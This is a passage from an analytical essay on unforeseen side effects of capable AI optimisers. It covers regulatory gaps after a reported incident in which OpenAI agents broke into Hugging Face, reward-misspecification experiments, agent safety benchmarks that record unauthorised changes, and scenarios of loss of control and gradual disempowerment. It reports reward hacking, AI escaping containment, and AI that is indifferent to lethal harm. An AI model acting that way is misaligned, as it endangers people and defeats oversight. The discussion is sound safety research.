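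Lawyers also disagree about how the law applies to the attack on Hugging Face. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that the EU AI Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and the model involved was unreleased. MLex (2026) adds that this exclusion does not cover testing in the real world, and that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a contained test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws, which share a definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI finds it far from clear that the attack met this definition, because three of its four categories require actual harm.

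Requirements for staged release are weaker. The code mentions gradual access only as an example of a safety measure, so a provider can choose others. If a provider judges a model's risks unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Company policies have similar gaps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks, so it is built around dangers people have already identified. After an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI promised to let users opt in to early testing and to give testers' impressions more weight in release decisions. These measures are better suited to finding unexpected problems, because a tester can report that something feels wrong without knowing which rule it breaks.

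| Provision | When it applies | Would it catch an effect nobody had listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | After the provider links its model to a listed harm | Rarely, because somebody has to find the link first |
| Staged access | If the provider chooses it | Sometimes, if the effect is quick and visible on a small scale |
| Withdrawal or recall | After the provider judges the risk unacceptable | No, but it can limit the damage |
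| Open-ended testing | When the provider evaluates the model | Sometimes, if the behaviour appears in tests |
| Monitoring after release | While the model is on the market | More often than the others, if outsiders choose what to examine |

The code requires tests to include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. Providers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The code's examples of monitoring include watching public forums for patterns of use, and Hennis points out that this could have found the wiki posts. The Commission's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, covered external evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq.

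Inside the company, the code favours assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this division of responsibilities because the Commission considers it the area most in need of clarification. Such an executive has less reason than the head of product to overlook a problem, but still works for the company that would lose money from a recall.

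Even the monitoring rules are limited to *systemic risks*, which arise from the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. Providers only have to consider the listed monitoring methods, most of which track models and their users. If a model's advice slowly changed how farmers treated their cattle, and the new treatment harmed vultures, the model's logs might show thousands of satisfied farmers, and someone would still have to count the vultures to detect the harm.

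## Would a more capable system foresee more harm or cause more?

Most of the clues that diclofenac might kill vultures existed before farmers gave it to cattle, but nobody connected them. A system that had read all the literature in pharmacology and ecology might have connected them, and might have suggested first feeding meat from treated cattle to a few captive birds. Computing power also helps when the links are known but too numerous to check by hand, as in the Spanish grid before the blackout. A system with access to a whole country's health records could find a small rise in the death rate that no doctor would notice.

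A capable optimiser also has reason to protect whatever its own objective depends on. Soil from cleared hillsides settles in reservoirs and leaves less room for water, so a dam operator that understood erosion and planned decades ahead would pay to keep the forest upstream. Birds and villagers who use the forest would benefit, although the operator's objective includes neither. The operator would have no such reason to protect the fishery downstream, because the turbines run just as well without it.

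### When reach grows faster than foresight

More capable systems also act faster and on a larger scale. To see how this combines with better foresight, suppose an optimiser takes N actions, each of which would cause one unit of harm by default. It foresees a share f of these harms, and its objective gives weight to a share c of the ones it foresees. It avoids only the harms that meet both conditions, so the total harm is N × (1 − fc).

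| Optimiser | Actions, N | Share foreseen, f | Harm if every foreseen harm counts | Harm if half of them count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 50% | 5 | 7.5 |
| Better informed | 10 | 90% | 1 | 5.5 |
| Better informed and faster | 100 | 90% | 10 | 55 |
| Perfectly informed and faster | 100 | 100% | 0 | 50 |

Raising f from 50% to 90% cuts the unforeseen harm by four-fifths, but a tenfold increase in activity more than cancels the gain. If activity only tripled, the total would fall from 5 to 3. The table also optimistically treats f as fixed. It may fall as N rises, because a powerful optimiser can reach unprecedented states, where past data are least informative. In the last column, half the harm remains even with perfect foresight.

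### A room without oxygen

Suppose an AI system controls the air in a data centre and aims to minimise damage to the equipment. Fire and corrosion both need oxygen, so the system replaces oxygen with nitrogen until oxygen's share of the air falls from 21% to 8%. The servers run as well as before, but a technician who walks in collapses from lack of oxygen.

If the system did not know that people need oxygen, or that anyone was coming, the cause was ignorance. A sensor on the door or basic facts about physiology would change the plan, provided the objective gives some weight to people. But if the system predicted the collapse to the minute and went ahead because its objective counts only equipment, the cause was indifference, and better sensors would improve the prediction without changing the plan.

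If a system predicts a harm but is indifferent to it, the harm is unanticipated only from the designers' point of view. They may be as surprised as the farmers who used diclofenac, and they might not notice the problem for years. As long as the system needs technicians to replace failed disks, it will keep the air breathable during their visits so that they can do the work. Once robots can replace the disks, the system no longer has that reason to keep the air breathable.

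In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated indifference with an imaginary device that has no mind and makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. The user, who is in a wheelchair, wants to rescue their mother from a burning building, so they specify a large distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The device also steers away from any future in which the user presses its regret button, so a falling beam kills the user before they can press it. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all the values by which the user would judge the result.

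Some readers have taken Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" to claim that a superintelligent machine would struggle to understand human values. In a note added in May 2024, he rejects that reading and says his point is how much one would have to specify to make such a machine want the right things. The essay is less convincing as a description of current AI. The device it imagines accepts only a formula, whereas developers train language models on human writing and judgements, so a model can respond to considerations that nobody listed. That advantage may weaken when developers also reward a model heavily for something easy to measure, as OpenAI did with users' clicks.

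### Limits that intelligence does not remove

In some systems, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error of size ε doubles every T days, it reaches size E after

t = T × log₂(E/ε)

days. With T = 2, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by about 20 days, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about 40. This limits forecasts of particular events more than forecasts of averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain on the Zambezi delta on a given day next year, but an operator can still predict that storing every flood will keep the plain dry.

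A forecast can also change what it describes. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical algorithm that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of those people steal because they cannot find work, and the police use the same scores to decide whom to investigate. Suppose the share of people arrested is 2% plus half the share the algorithm predicts. Then only a prediction of 4% would come true. A more capable forecaster could work this out and correctly predict 4%, but its forecast would have doubled the share arrested from 2% to 4%.

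Other facts are unavailable when the system has to decide. For example, an office agent may be unable to tell whether a request is delayed or lost.

### Tests of stronger and weaker agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt examined what happens when a stronger optimiser pursues a faulty objective. They wrote nine proxy rewards that each misstated the true reward, and trained neural networks of different sizes to maximise them in four simulations: motorway traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

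| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True reward as agents grew larger |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of journey time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID policy | Penalises illness too little | No fall |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
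| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Fall, but not a sudden one |

When the proxy was average speed, small agents slowed the traffic slightly so that their car could join the motorway. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road, which can produce a higher average. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, and a merging car would slow everyone to 27. If that car stops on the slip road instead, its passenger never arrives, but the average over all 21 cars is 28.6.

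The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the simulations, even where the true reward fell, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have seen little wrong. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents by comparing their choices with those of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

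Whether some of these results count as failures depends on how the true reward is defined. The larger insulin agents reduced patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger agents' treatment cost more than it saved, though many patients would still choose it. Size is also only one kind of capability. In Riverraid, the proxy that undervalued smooth movement looked harmless as agents got larger, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

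These agents were small, each learned a single task, and nothing in training rewarded them for finding out what people really wanted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that greater capability can make a system's indifference more harmful, but it does not test whether greater capability makes a system less ignorant.

More recent tests, which use language-model agents, are more encouraging. *LPS-Bench* (2026) covers long computer tasks with both ordinary and hostile users, and finds that models that follow instructions better generally also act more safely. However, some models, particularly open-weight ones, still acted on assumptions they had not checked. The comparison also excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, and less capable agents may do much of their damage in those runs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, also concludes that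 capability and safety improve only partly together, and reports that safety training reduced vulnerability more than general progress would predict. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, even agents that met the user's goal sometimes made unauthorised changes.

In BACKDROP, Claude Fable 5.1 dealt well with failed writes but poorly with text suggesting a change to another app, so capability may help more with checking facts than with judging permission. Two hazards are too few to show a pattern. These tests also involve harm that a grader can find as soon as the run ends, so we can learn little from them about harms like the loss of the vultures.

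### From side effects to catastrophe

Several researchers have extended these arguments to *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms by who was responsible and what they intended. A harm is "bigger than expected" when the developers did not foresee a large effect on society. Their example is a chatbot that often advises people to get some distance from sources of stress. It does well in a trial that recruits individuals, but after release, whole groups of friends receive the same advice, encourage one another, and leave their jobs or courses together. A harm is "worse than expected" when the developers wanted a large effect and got a bad one. For instance, an email assistant earns more approval when it makes users nervous about offending people, and it gradually teaches them to distrust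 one another.

In their most extreme fictional story, companies automate management, then engineering, then nearly everything else. Automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because human partners are slower. Living standards rise at first. But the firms no longer need people as workers or customers, and they eventually use up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. By the time people agree this is happening, they depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down safely. The story has the same structure as the server room example once robots can replace the disks.

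*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could harm people without any dramatic event. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, soldiers and general cooperation. The paper argues that if AI does the work, companies and governments can prosper while neglecting people, and those that keep humans involved will lose to competitors that do not. Institutions also weaken each other, for example when companies use their new wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

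The dependency in this argument is real, and few economic models would include it. But losing it may not be enough to end the protection. Norway's government has drawn much of its income from oil for decades, and its citizens still vote and receive generous public services. However, Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, and the oil industry never replaced most human work.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes damage that builds up unevenly and ends in a sudden collapse. Many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment, gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an ordinary shock can bring it down. In the paper's 2040 scenario, cyberattacks cut power on three continents, unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate a response, and wars follow. Kasirzadeh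 supports the idea of cascades partly with Buldyrev's model of coupled networks. That support is weaker than it looks, because when Korkali's team added the physics of power flow, connections between networks usually reduced the damage.

Official assessments are more cautious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant ones, and warns that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. The report appeared in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists gradual loss among the ways people could lose control. It also calls current capabilities insufficient,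 but cites the February report for this, so the two judgements are not independent.

### Many agents acting on one system

Suppose 1,000 farms share an aquifer, and each has its own irrigation agent. Pumping extra water earns a farm £100 a year but lowers the water table slightly, which costs every farm £0.20. Each agent predicts all of this correctly and still pumps, because its own farm gains a net £99.80. When all 1,000 agents do the same, every farm gains £100 and loses £200. Better foresight would not change this, because each agent's objective leaves out the other 999 farms. An agreement to pump less would help, and capable agents might be good at negotiating one.

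Many copies of an AI system can cause harm that one copy would not, even when the copies have no conflict of interest. Critch and Russell point out that a bot can harmlessly suggest lunch in Central Park to one person, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park. They conclude that an AI system needs to know roughly how many copies of itself are running and should act more cautiously when there are many.

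Copies of a model also share its faults. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses large groups of agents built on the same model. For illustration, suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a serious fault in their agent. If the faults are independent, about ten firms have one in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. If all the firms use one model and any fault is in that model, none of them fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail at once in the other year. The average is ten a year in both cases, but adding firms does not spread the risk in the second.

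Faults can also pass between agents. If each compromised agent compromises R others on average, one initial fault leads to 1/(1 − R) compromised agents in total, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. Once R exceeds 1, the fault can spread through much of the population. Dividing agents into separate groups lowers R but does not remove a fault they all share from the start. Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible, partly because they assume a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. A shared model also lets one correction reach every user.

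There may be no single owner who can stop such a failure. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. One organisation can change or switch off every agent it runs. The open internet has no central authority, so remedies there depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

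### Reasons to doubt the catastrophe arguments

Ecosystems and societies often have several ways of doing the same job. If three species can each pollinate a crop and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, all three fail only once in 1,000 cases. When India's vultures died, dogs ate some of the carcasses instead, which led to more rabies. Redundancy gives less protection against a cause that affects every substitute, such as a shortage of oxygen. An optimiser may also remove spare capacity as waste.

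People have also recovered from past disasters. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the world is now so closely connected that a local crisis can become a global one, as COVID-19 did. But most economies and supply chains recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so although it is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

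Early harm may also prompt people to act. Governments phased out CFCs, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. Kulveit and colleagues expect correction to be harder in their scenario because rapid economic growth may hide the loss of human influence, and the people who noticed the loss would have less power to reverse it. This is plausible for the later stages, but in the early stages voters who lost their jobs would notice and could still vote.

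*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption made by both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while society weakens. AI development needs chips, electricity, investors and political stability, which a society in serious trouble might be unable to supply. Progress would then stall before the damage became irreversible. Even so, systems already in use could still cause a collapse.

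None of these accounts gives a probability. Critch and Russell's classification is designed to cover every type of harm, but it does not show how often any of them occurs. Kulveit and colleagues set out six claims. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 53% chance that all six are true. At 60% each, the chance is about 5%. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between those figures, and a catastrophe could also happen without all six being true. Kasirzadeh leaves to other work both the probabilities and the thresholds at which accumulated damage would become critical, so nobody can yet measure how close a society is to such a threshold.
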